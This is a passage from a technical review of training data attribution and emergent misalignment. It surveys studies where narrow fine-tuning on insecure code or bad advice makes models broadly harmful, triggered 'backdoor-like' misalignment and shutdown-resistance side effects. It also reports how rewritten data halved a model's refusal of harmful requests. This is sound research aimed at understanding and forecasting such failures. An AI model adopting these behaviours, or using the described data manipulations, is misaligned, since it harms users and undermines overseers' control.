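The most direct use of an influence score is to remove or repeat highly ranked examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 predicted to encourage abstention most ("helpful") and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most ("harmful"). They repeated the fine-tuning from the start with one of these sets deleted, given double weight or rewritten.

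Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight did not reliably change the behaviour more than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes changed it in the wrong direction. Selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 also showed no consistent relationship between the number of examples and the size of the effect.

Rewriting kept each question and replaced the answer with a statement that the model could not answer. This had a much larger effect, as the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained shows:

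| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect, so the behaviour appears to change gradually rather than all at once. The gain was largest on the kinds of unanswerable question that the researchers used to compute the scores.

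Rewriting answers in OLMo2-7B's data to make the model comply with harmful requests produced a similar pattern. Its score on HarmBench, a test of refusing such requests, fell from 84% to 42% when the rewritten examples were "helpful" ones and to 63% when they were random. Deleting the "helpful" examples instead lowered the score only to 82.5%.

These results support using influence scores to find relevant questions, but not to predict the effect of reweighting, which is what the formula estimates. One plausible reason deletion did so little is that the model learned much the same behaviour from the other 62,400 examples. Rewriting adds answers that conflict with the old behaviour, and the other examples cannot substitute for those answers. Every run used the same data order, so the effect of order on the results was not tested.

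Even a correct forecast can rest on a wrong account of the mechanism, as it did for the "almost equal" bracket strings in *Patterning*.

### When a model generates its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. These responses, called rollouts, are the training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one rollout can also change the data the model generates later. An influence estimate that assumes a fixed dataset leaves out this part of the effect.

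*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in this setting. The experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a behaviour with a known cause. After a brief warm-up on ten examples pairing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", the model went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

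An earlier experiment with nearly the same design had confirmed the cause by retraining. Removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds, and removing the same number of random rollouts made no difference.

The attribution methods found the training steps in which the model was learning something. When they ranked rollouts by the gradient of the step they came from, about 40% of the top-ranked rollouts had earned the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking by the size of the gradient alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. This is because the algorithm learns only from groups of responses with different rewards, and the bonus creates such differences. Among the early steps with any learning, the methods did no better than chance at finding rollouts that had earned the bonus.

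Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response, using newly generated responses because the training logs had not kept the original text. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it, where guessing gives 50%. The probability the model assigned to each response predicted the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal corrected for this probability, the direction of the gradient scored 49%, 62% and 63% in the three seeds, and its size scored 73%, 52% and 74%. The result was also unstable within a single model: on a second set of responses from the second seed's model, the score for direction fell from 62% to 53%.

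In all three seeds, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in the expected direction, as long as the target came from responses where the word occurred naturally. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, but the experiment covers only one small model and a one-word planted behaviour.

### What better estimates repair

Averaging influence scores over seeds reduces noise. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores from three standard attribution methods are inconsistent when only the order of the training data changes, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging several runs of a method as common practice. Averaging does not correct for redundancy, because two interchangeable documents each score zero under every seed.

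Averaging influence estimates across runs can also miss a change in the share of runs that follow each rule. Suppose there are 20 contrary examples, and each run learns the shortcut if the number of contrary examples falls below its own threshold, with thresholds spread evenly between 15 and 25. Removing one example moves a tenth of the runs to the shortcut. But each run's score is flat on both sides of its threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the average of the derivatives.

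In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) predict the whole distribution of results across runs instead of the mean. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. Ranking examples by their average effect over seeds would have placed that one too low. Their method estimates the new distribution by adjusting each trained model slightly, so it could still miss runs that would switch to a different rule.

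Methods that follow the whole training run, such as MAGIC, address the problem with the last checkpoint because they count an example's contribution at the time it occurred. They still produce one derivative per example, so they do not capture thresholds or redundancy. Lee and colleagues add that an example's helpful and harmful effects at different stages could cancel in the total. The total may then correctly describe the example's overall effect without showing its part in a particular transition. Reporting each stage separately avoids this but takes more computation.

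Datamodels are fitted to models retrained without large parts of the data, so they can detect redundancy that removing one example at a time cannot. If each of the two interchangeable documents from the earlier example is included in a random half of the training sets, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. This fit correctly identifies both documents as important and predicts the full loss when both are removed, but it wrongly predicts that removing one would cause half that loss.

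Heidari and colleagues replace the sum with a compact combination of products, which can represent both redundancy and examples that work only together. They tested this on small transformers that had to combine three arithmetic steps, with training data divided into 24 groups. After retraining on about 1,000 of the nearly 17 million possible combinations of groups, they found that their method's prediction error was 89% lower than a linear datamodel's. In a more ordinary task, fine-tuning on facts, the share of variance explained rose only from 58% to 67%. The method needs hundreds of retrainings and works with groups of examples, which someone has to choose first.

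Retraining is also the only one of these approaches that can account for a model that generates its own data, but only if each run repeats the reinforcement learning from the start.

A datamodel also depends on how much data the retraining runs leave out. In the invented case, a random half of the training set contains about 15 of the 30 contrary examples, and only about one in ten models trained on such halves would follow the general rule. Models trained on halves with more contrary examples would follow it more often, so a datamodel could still detect that those examples matter. With 100 contrary examples, almost every half would contain enough to produce the general rule, so the datamodel would give the contrary examples coefficients close to zero. The curator would have to leave out much more than half of the data to discover that the rule depended on them.

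## A worked case: narrow fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues first described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with Python code that had a security flaw the answer did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

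At least two rules fit the original training data: "write insecure code and otherwise behave normally" and "behave harmfully". Both lead to the same behaviour on every coding request but differ on almost everything else, so questions unrelated to code serve as an OOD test. Most of the evidence points to a more gradual change than a switch between these rules, although the case looks like a natural example of such a switch in a large model.

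### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the insecure code or bad advice in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss. But that character also behaves badly in other situations, so the fine-tuned model does too.

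To test this, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made their answers less harmful.

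Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

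An experiment by Betley and colleagues also fits this explanation. They fine-tuned base models, which have had only pretraining, on insecure code. 58% of the answers were misaligned when the training format attributed the code to an "assistant", compared with 6% when it attributed the same code to a second user.

However, the fine-tuned models do not all turn into the same character. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had increased. The study used only one seed for each combination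 of model and dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But a switch between just two fixed rules would not produce so many different profiles.

### Removing and selecting bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how much different bad examples contribute to misalignment. Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For each version of the data they trained 12 models, combining four sets of starting values for the added weights with three data orders. Each model answered each of 44 questions ten times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9. Answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned.

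The researchers used influence functions to rank the training examples by their estimated effect on the behaviour φ, a contrast between misaligned and aligned answers to the same question. They then retrained the model without a fifth of the data.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random fifth | about 45% |
| Without the most influential fifth | about 40% |
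| Without the least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Removing 1,180 random examples made almost no difference, which suggests that the bad advice is highly redundant. Removing the least influential examples made the model more misaligned, so they had been limiting misalignment even though their advice was also bad. However, models trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned.

Training on the most influential 5% of the examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, higher than training on the full dataset did, while training on another 5% produced only about 20%. Even a random 5% led to slightly more misalignment than all the data, so more bad advice does not always make a model worse.

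Paulo and colleagues tested whether the middle of the ranking was informative too by dividing the examples into ten equal groups by influence and training a separate model on each. The most influential group had a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential had a rate about 20 points below. The rates in between mostly followed the ranking, with some exceptions. If a few special examples had caused the misalignment, one or two groups would have stood out and the rest would have been alike.

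Part of the difference comes from how well the models learned the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Low-influence examples may teach bad advice less effectively.

### The apparent threshold between 1% and 5%

Training on 1% of the bad advice produced little misalignment, while 5% produced about as much as the full dataset. If 1% gives less than a tenth of the full effect and 5% gives more than nine tenths, the steepness h in the dose-response formula is at least 2.7, which makes the response look like a threshold.

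But the smaller datasets also meant much less training. The models went through the data once, in batches of 16, so 59 examples gave only four weight updates. The learning rate rose to its maximum over the first ten updates and then fell steadily to zero, so all four updates were small. Adding up the learning rates gives a rough measure of the total amount of training, if every run used this schedule:

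| Share of the data | Examples | Updates | Total training, in updates at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 4 | about 1 |
| 5% | 295 | 19 | about 10 |
| 20% | 1,180 | 74 | about 37 |
| 100% | 5,900 | 369 | about 185 |

Between 1% and 5%, the number of examples rises fivefold but the amount of training rises about tenfold. The model trained on 1% had hardly started learning when its run ended.

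Paulo and colleagues also repeated the examples to keep the number of updates roughly constant. Training on the most influential 1% (59 examples) for about 100 passes produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, so the threshold mainly reflects the number of updates. The choice of examples still matters, because the least influential 1% barely raised the rate of misalignment even with the same number of updates.

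Repeating examples to make up for the missing updates hardly changed the results of removing a fifth of the data, so the difference in training time does not explain them.

### What makes an example influential

The most influential examples tended to be confident and plainly wrong. One told a customer service representative to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but hardly malicious. The researchers also had a language model score the examples for traits such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm, but selecting data by these scores changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence did. An example's length and the model's loss on it predicted very little.

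WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was also less useful for ranking the bad advice. Removing the 20% of it that WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, but removing examples by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing them by WildGuard's scores.

Paulo and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on the same data, but the most influential examples differed between models. For career and education advice, some pairs of models gave negatively correlated rankings of examples by influence. Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Influence scores from another model still helped in choosing which examples to remove, but generally less than scores from the model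 itself.

### Mixing bad data with good

The experiments above used only bad advice, whereas a real fine-tuning dataset is more likely to contain some bad examples among many good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice it was trained on was subtly wrong. When it was trained on code, misalignment appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure, and it was mild.

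Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with three seeds for each mixture of good and bad data. When 90% of the financial advice was wrong, 23% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful if the errors were obvious and 39% if they were subtle. When 75% was wrong, the rates were 9.5% for obvious errors and 5% for subtle ones, and at 50% or less both were zero. With flawed code, the rate was zero at every proportion tested. These results need some caution because the paper's table for health advice repeats the finance figures exactly, and its text is inconsistent about the effect of 10% to 25% bad data.

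Other tests detect effects from much less bad data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical advice to ordinary instruction data and tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat and tested GPT-4o on the usual questions. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data.

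| Study | Model and bad data | Test | Lowest share of bad data with a reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, wrong health advice | Unrelated questions | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, insecure code | Unrelated questions | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, wrong financial advice | Unrelated questions | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, flawed code | Unrelated questions | None up to 90% |
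| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, insecure code | Unrelated questions | Below 0.4% misaligned at all shares up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, insecure code | The same questions, answered as a Python string | 5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong medical advice | Honesty under pressure | 1% (honesty score 25% lower) |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong medical advice | Honesty under pressure | 1% (honesty score 8% lower) |

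The doses range from 1% to more than 90%, so there is no general threshold for emergent misalignment. Evidence for a threshold can be weak even within one study. Hu and colleagues report that Llama needed about 30% bad data to become clearly more deceptive. Its deception rate rose from 26% with no bad data to 31% at that dose, but fell back to 27% when half of the data was bad, so the peak at 30% may well be noise.

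The good examples seem to matter as much as the bad ones. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, 295 pieces of bad advice on their own made OLMo about as misaligned as the full dataset did. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about the same number of bad examples mixed with 5,700 good ones, so that 5% were bad, and its misalignment score stayed at zero. The models and subjects differ, but the comparison suggests that the ratio of good to bad examples matters here, unlike in the poisoning experiments, where a few hundred documents were enough to implant a backdoor at any dataset size. Good advice contradicts the rule "behave harmfully", while the clean text in a poisoned dataset doesn't contradict the backdoor.

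### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

The Python test shows that good data can confine the misalignment instead of removing it. When asked to answer with a Python string, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers 22% of the time if 20% of their training data was insecure code, and 25% of the time if 90% was. Most of the increase had therefore occurred by the 20% mark. Without the Python instruction, the models looked aligned on the same questions at every proportion tested.

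This resembles a backdoor, but nobody planted a trigger. The mixed data fit a third rule, "behave harmfully when the prompt looks like a coding task", which the ordinary chat examples do not contradict. In a second experiment, only the recipes with fish or other seafood contained poison. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

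Two other studies found similar results. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model had learned to give bad medical advice after a trigger. Raising the proportion of benign data from its lowest setting to its highest only reduced misalignment after the trigger from 22.8% to 18.5%. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated chat data to bad advice reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but did not eliminate it.

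Dubiński and colleagues found that the overall rate of misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on certain questions did not. On some it jumped suddenly above a particular share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models each at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code to check that the peaks were not noise.

### How scoring can create a threshold

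Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned if its score falls below a cut-off, which can make a gradual change look sudden, just as exact-match scoring can. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 30, and a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. If the average falls in equal steps from 75 to 60 to 45, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.1% to 2% to 16%.

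Wang and colleagues' results look similar. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, well below the share at which harmful answers appeared. The misalignment score at 5% was still zero.

Low rates are also unreliable. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but unusual datasets, and found misalignment rates of 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.5% for toilet humour. So a rate of 5%, like the one for subtly wrong financial advice at a 75% dose, may not reflect anything specific to bad advice.

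### The dispute over a sudden transition

The strongest claim of a switch is about what happens during a single training run. In 2025, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models with rank-1 LoRA, which restricts the change in a weight matrix to the product of two vectors. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that models in several families and sizes learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The transition showed in the weights and in how misalignment changed when they scaled the learned direction.

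Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. To detect a change of direction in the weights, they took two vectors from each checkpoint, one to the checkpoint five steps earlier and one to the checkpoint five steps later. The cosine between the two is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and rises if they turn.

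The researchers saw a spike at around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the signal had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that the signal does not reliably indicate when misalignment begins.

This casts serious doubt on the spike as evidence of a switch, but it does not show that Turner and colleagues' transition was an error. The replication used one base model, mainly one dataset, and eight questions to test behaviour. Its text also compares the spike in a rank-1 model with misalignment scores from a model with a much larger adapter, which weakens the comparison.

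Rao and colleagues also found an artefact in their results. At first, training a misaligned model on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and renewed training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

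Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly fast recovery, in which fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The same length check would show whether this result has a similar cause. Curators should make the good and bad versions of an example differ only in the feature under study, because a model can respond to length or format instead.

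Even a confirmed transition during training would not establish a threshold in the amount of data that causes misalignment, because the final rate of misalignment could still rise smoothly with that amount.

### Late onset and early stopping

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others were significantly more misaligned with only one seed. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect.

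In the affected runs, the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its alignment score was still close to that of the secure copy. The score then fell sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance, though a small increase in misalignment could go undetected.

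Early stopping worked much less well with medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, typically when they had learned only about 39% of the task, and stopping early never both prevented misalignment and kept 90% of the performance. One likely reason is that reckless medical advice is closer to the test questions about harm and safety. The claim that the effect is rare and avoidable applies to insecure code but not to bad advice.

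Schreiber and Goldstein also summarize work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and that alignment deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. This order fits a model that first learns the narrow task and later extends it. Two models trained on identical data can therefore receive very different scores if one stopped training earlier, as happened with the 1% and 5% datasets.

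### Are there two separate solutions?

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to look for a second, better-aligned solution. Some schedules raised the rate repeatedly, which could push the model from one solution into another. The researchers searched for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest difference within such a pair shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so it was probably noise.

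In most of the experiments, misalignment increased smoothly as the training loss fell. This looks like a gradual shift, in which the model becomes more broadly harmful as it learns the narrow task better. However, if one solution is much easier to reach than the others, every learning-rate schedule may lead to it.

There is some evidence that a narrow solution exists. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who added a training penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. With this penalty, a model could learn to give bad advice in one area without becoming broadly misaligned. When training continued without the penalty, even briefly, the misalignment spread. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution needs smaller weight changes and is more stable than the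 narrow one. This resembles the explanation of grokking in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, although here the favoured solution is the more harmful one.

These studies don't show a clear split between seeds at a fixed dose. The closest result comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format. Every example included an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. When tested without this instruction, the models from nine of the runs rarely or never identified as Hitler. But when the researchers used the format and told the models to be funny when role-playing, some never identified as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

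The random seed can therefore determine whether 90 examples have a large effect or none, at least when a cue is present. Nine models are too few to show whether the outcomes form two clusters or a wide spread. The dose series on insecure code and financial advice used only three to six models per dose, which could easily be too few to reveal such a split.

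## Forecasting side effects before training

The emergent misalignment results all came from fine-tuning a model and then testing it, which is slow and expensive with a large model. A curator would rather know how a dataset will affect a model before training on it. The curator can read the data, make a statistical forecast from several measurements of the data and the model, look at how the model represents the data before fine-tuning, or train a small model first and extrapolate.

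A method needs only the direction and rough size of the change to forecast a shift, but to forecast a switch it would have to detect how close the data are to a threshold and estimate what share of training runs will end up on each side.

### Reading the data

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with side effects that a reader would not expect. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues published 6,575 such datasets in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026). They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, encouraging people to drive after drinking, and talking like someone from the nineteenth century. For each behaviour, they looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that made Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, show that behaviour more often.

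About a third of the collection came from an evolutionary search. One language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turned each description into examples. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on those examples and measured the target behaviour, while other language-model judges rated how ordinary the data looked and how unexpected the side effect would be. The search kept the best descriptions and made small edits to them, repeating this for 40 rounds and about 190,000 fine-tuning runs. The rest of the collection came from methods that rewrote or filtered existing data. To be included, a dataset had to raise the behaviour above the untrained model's normal range, according to a judge that the search had not used.

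One of the datasets contains dinner ideas for leftover chicken and an explanation of why people "carry the one" when adding numbers. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home".

To test whether people could foresee such effects, Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick the side effect from the list of eight behaviours. In 63% of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset induced. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did so in 86%. Guessing would score 50%, because most of the datasets induce several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. If only the behaviour the search had targeted counts, the researchers score 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol 57% and guessing 12.5%.

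Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 57% to 86% comes from one answer, "resisting shutdown". The model usually gave this answer when it missed the target, and 43 of the 64 datasets induced that behaviour. Someone who gave the same answer for every dataset would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did.

The 64 datasets were not a random sample either. Three language models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower effort setting, had already tried to identify the target of every dataset in the collection. The study then chose two datasets per behaviour for each number of models that had succeeded (zero, one, two or three). This fixes the three models' average success on the chosen datasets at 50%, whatever it was in the whole collection, so the 57% depends heavily on the mix. The human participants' result also depends heavily on it, since they scored 24 points above chance on datasets whose target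 all three models had identified but only 5 points above on those whose target none had.

The rates are an even weaker guide to ordinary data. The evolutionary search favoured datasets whose effects its judges did not expect, which makes the collection unusually hard. But the participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was on the list, which a developer would not know. Nobody had such a list for the business data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. The study included no harmless datasets, so it does not show how often a reader would raise a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.8 was also tested without a list and named up to four possible side effects for each dataset. Its best guess fully matched the target for 19% of the collection and did not match at all for another 19%.

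These side effects also look more like shifts than switches. In an extended version of the collection, the researchers fine-tuned again on 540 datasets, and only 66% met the criterion for the target behaviour a second time. But the old and new scores correlated at 0.96, and the datasets that failed mostly had weak effects originally. Most of them probably slipped below the cut-off rather than jumping between two distinct outcomes. A forecaster could therefore do well on this collection without being able to predict a switch.

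Large datasets are even harder to check by reading. In Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments, 500 sentences out of 100,000 could change how the models generalized. A random sample of 150 sentences would contain none of them almost half the time (0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47), and a reader who found one would see only a correct, harmless sentence.

### Combining four signals

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for this task. It has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each answer is an estimated probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer. They counted an increase only if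 it was statistically significant and larger than the same model's usual change after fine-tuning on harmless factual data.

The main score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure increased than to a random case in which it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 70%, 40% and 20% to three cases in which the failure increased, and 50% and 10% to two in which it did not. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster can score well even if all its probabilities are too high.

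Frontier models that read 100 of the training examples and answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers' own forecaster scored 0.801 using four signals:

- The base rate is how often the failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs, which used other models and datasets.
- Coherence measures how consistently the data push towards that failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and a second model turns the report into a rating.
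- Breadth is the highest coherence rating that the dataset receives for any failure mode.
- Susceptibility is how often the target model picks the bad answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression converts the signals into a probability p. With each signal rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × susceptibility

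Coherence and breadth are so highly correlated (0.97) that the regression cannot separate their effects, so the negative weight on coherence does not mean that coherent bad data are safer. Dropping coherence left the AUROC practically unchanged. Without either measure, the forecaster no longer uses the content of the dataset, and the AUROC falls to 0.736.

The base rate alone scores 0.713, better than any of the directly prompted models. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so it can't help choose between datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets within one failure mode at a time, the base rate scored exactly 0.5 and the full forecaster scored 0.79.

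The forecaster is much less informative about differences between models. Only susceptibility varies from one target model to another, and its effect is small. Yet the researchers attributed about 40% of the variation in their training results to how particular models and datasets combined, although that figure includes label noise. The AUROC of 0.801 is also less certain than 426 test questions would suggest, because they cover only nine datasets, six of which are versions of the same chat corpus. When the researchers divided the models and datasets at random instead, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

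The benchmark provides little evidence on switches. In its closest equivalent to a dose series, sycophantic examples were mixed into the chat corpus at 10%, 25% and 50%. Failures became only slightly more common as the dose rose, so there was no steep threshold to predict in that range. Many of the thresholds in earlier sections lie below 10%. A summary of the data would also be much the same just below a threshold as just above it. If bad examples made up 1% of a 1,000-example dataset, a random sample of 150 would miss all ten about 20% of the time.

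The benchmark also has only one outcome for each combination of model, dataset and failure mode. If half of all seeds would lead to the failure, the best possible forecast is 50%, which is also what a forecaster with no information might give. Checking that forecast would require repeated runs with different seeds.

### Looking inside the untrained model

A model's internal activity can contain information about a dataset that is not obvious from its text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use this activity to imitate the effect of training. They run each training example through the untrained model and record the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes on, at the last token. They average these over all n examples:

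h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

They then ask the untrained model test questions while adding this average to its activity a at every layer:

a′ = a + αh̄

The coefficient α sets the strength of the effect. If the altered model mentions pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same result. On Qwen3-14B, this took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning.

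The researchers tested it on data that would make a model favour a particular animal, place or politician. People and language models had first removed any example that seemed related to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
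| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third is in the right direction but misses nearly all of the change, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the rate for New York City, to 0.8%, so some general effect of fine-tuning probably outweighed the bias in the data. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the actual rate was 63.4%.

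Even these results overstate how well the method predicts, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result as the prediction. Someone making a real forecast would have to choose α without knowing the outcome.

The Reagan case also shows why the method would struggle to predict a switch. Raising α from 1 to 2 generally raised the predicted rate slightly, to about 20%. At α = 3, the rate fell to 12% or less because the model began producing repetitive nonsense. No setting came near 98%. Adding a fixed set of numbers to a network's activity can strengthen tendencies it already has, but it does not create the new mechanism that training might.

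An average also doesn't reflect the amount of data. With α at 1, the method predicted 15.6% from four examples and 16.6% from 256, while the real training set had 8,747. If the mixture were the same, it would therefore give much the same forecast for amounts of data on either side of a threshold. A small cluster of unusual examples also barely changes the average. A cluster that makes up 0.5% of the data moves it by only 0.5% of the distance between the cluster and the rest.

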